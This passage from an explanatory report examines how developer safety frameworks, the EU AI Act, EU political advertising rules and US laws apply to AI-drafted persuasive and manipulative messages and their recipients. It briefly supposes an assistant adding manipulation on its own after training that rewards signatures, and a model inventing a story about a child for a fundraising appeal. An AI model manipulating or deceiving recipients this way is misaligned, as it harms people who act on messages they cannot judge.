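Leading developers also have frameworks for testing, before release, whether a new model is dangerously capable. OpenAI's framework used to include persuasion, but Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release.

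There is a reasonable case for this change, because the harm a persuasive model does depends heavily on who uses it and whether anyone reads the messages, and a laboratory test measures neither. But while monitoring can reveal that someone is breaking the rules, it can't show how much a new model's messages persuade the people who receive them. OpenAI stopped measuring this a year before Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had beaten champion debaters at persuasion.

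Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the capabilities that its Frontier Safety Framework tracks in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe, large-scale harm as the likely result. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are part of DeepMind's research on how to measure this capability.

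Even this framework covers recipients only partly. Its definition concerns changes that happen during interactions with the model, so it can apply to a voter who answers an AI system's text messages but not to someone who only reads a letter the model drafted. The threshold is also far too high to protect one neighbour, which is appropriate for a framework about catastrophic misuse.

### The EU's ban on manipulative systems

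The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may sell, put into service or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
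3. As a result, the person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to "that person, another person or group of persons".

This wording doesn't require the manipulated person to be the system's user, so a recipient can qualify. The phrase "another person" also covers harm to someone who was never manipulated, such as a patient who suffers because a message deceived their carer into stopping treatment.

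The ban would almost certainly not cover M. The warning may well impair the neighbour's judgement, but an unwanted signature on a traffic petition isn't significant harm. A message that frightened the same neighbour into handing over their savings could meet all four conditions.

Liability under the Act depends on who sends the message. The Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use the systems under their own authority. A firm that uses an assistant to frighten elderly customers into buying worthless insurance is a deployer, and it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the ban. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers, so a resident who writes to a neighbour about a petition has no duties under the Act. Other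 laws against fraud or threats still apply.

The ban also applies to the assistant's developer, as the provider. How it applies is less clear when a user gets a manipulative message from a general-purpose assistant in breach of its terms. The case against the developer would be stronger if the assistant added the manipulation on its own, as could happen after training that rewards signatures. A regulator would still have to show that the technique was "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, which raises the long-standing problem of deciding what a model intends.

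### Labels and political advertising in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act, whose duties the original timetable scheduled for August 2026, contains three rules on disclosure that could affect recipients:

| What the law requires | Who must do it | Effect on a drafted letter |
|---|---|---|
| People who interact directly with an AI system must learn that it is one, unless this is obvious | Provider | None, because the neighbour deals with the user |
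| AI-generated text must carry a mark that software can detect | Provider | Little, because the neighbour can't see the mark, and it may not survive on paper |
| Text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must carry a disclosure that AI wrote it | Deployer | None for a private letter |

The third rule doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign that checks an AI-written article before publishing it under its own name may therefore not have to label it. Readers probably lose little as a result, because labels did little to change the effect of messages in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. The first rule matters more, because a voter who texts with a campaign's AI system can at least decide whether to continue.

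A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It covers messages that are paid for or sent as part of a campaign, if they come from political actors or are designed to influence an election, a referendum or a legislative or regulatory process, including local ones. Each ad must be labelled as political and name its sponsor. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The regulation forbids profiling people using sensitive data such as religion, ethnic origin or political opinions.

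These rules apply whether a person or a model wrote the ad. They restrict how a campaign profiles people but not how it writes messages. If a party asked an assistant for 20 versions of an ad and used an online platform to show each one to voters with a matching profile, it would need those voters' consent.

The sponsor, the firms that prepare or place the ad and the publisher share the duties and can be fined up to 6% of annual income or turnover. A developer whose assistant only drafts the words may be exempt as the supplier of an ancillary service. The regulation also exempts political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, so it doesn't cover the petition letter, even though the letter concerns a council decision. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their EU platforms, which protects users there from targeted political ads but also removes a cheap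 way for small campaigns to reach voters.

### US rules on AI political messages

The United States has no general federal law on manipulative AI. Existing rules mostly depend on how a message is sent, and they are strictest for phone calls. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled the next month that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use them. It later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and the company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million.

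Recipients of text messages have weaker protection. The same Act requires consent for texts from an automatic dialling system, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns usually text people from voter lists, so they can often avoid the requirement, whether or not AI wrote the text.

The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write new rules for AI, noting that the existing ban on fraudulently claiming to speak for another candidate or party applies whatever technology the sender uses. Federal rules also require political committees to identify themselves when they send more than 500 "substantially similar" emails, including emails made from a template with the recipient's name or occupation filled in. If a model writes each email from scratch, a committee could try to argue that no two are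 substantially similar, although a regulator might well answer that they make the same case for the same candidate.

State laws have focused on fake images, audio and video. According to the Post's article quoted by Slashdot, more than 30 states restrict deepfakes in campaigns, but they often lack the resources to enforce the laws, and opponents have challenged some as unconstitutional. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two such laws in California. These laws usually don't cover an honest-looking email full of false claims, because it contains no deepfake.

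An older California law comes closer to covering AI-drafted persuasion. Since 2019, it has been illegal there to use a bot online to influence someone's vote or sell them something while intending to mislead them about whether it is a bot and deceive them about the content. Anyone who discloses the bot avoids liability. The law defines a bot as an online account that acts with almost no human involvement, which could include an automated texting or social media system but not a person who reads a draft and sends it.

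In all these cases the law mainly targets the person or campaign that sends the message. Even the sender may face little legal risk for a false political claim, because the US Constitution protects much false speech about politics. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements for that reason. By contrast, a fundraiser who knowingly sends donors a story about an invented child can be prosecuted for fraud, even if an assistant made the child up. If the fundraiser believed the story, fraud would be much harder to prove, since it normally requires knowledge or recklessness. Donors could then lose their money to a falsehood that no human intended.

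Suing the developer instead would be difficult. US law generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, but it is disputed whether this protection covers text composed by a company's own model. Even without this protection, a donor would have to show that the developer was at fault and that the user's decision to send the appeal didn't relieve the developer of responsibility. A neighbour who signed because of M would have no claim worth bringing against anyone, since truthfully telling someone in a single letter that people will notice a missing signature is neither fraud nor, in most places, harassment.
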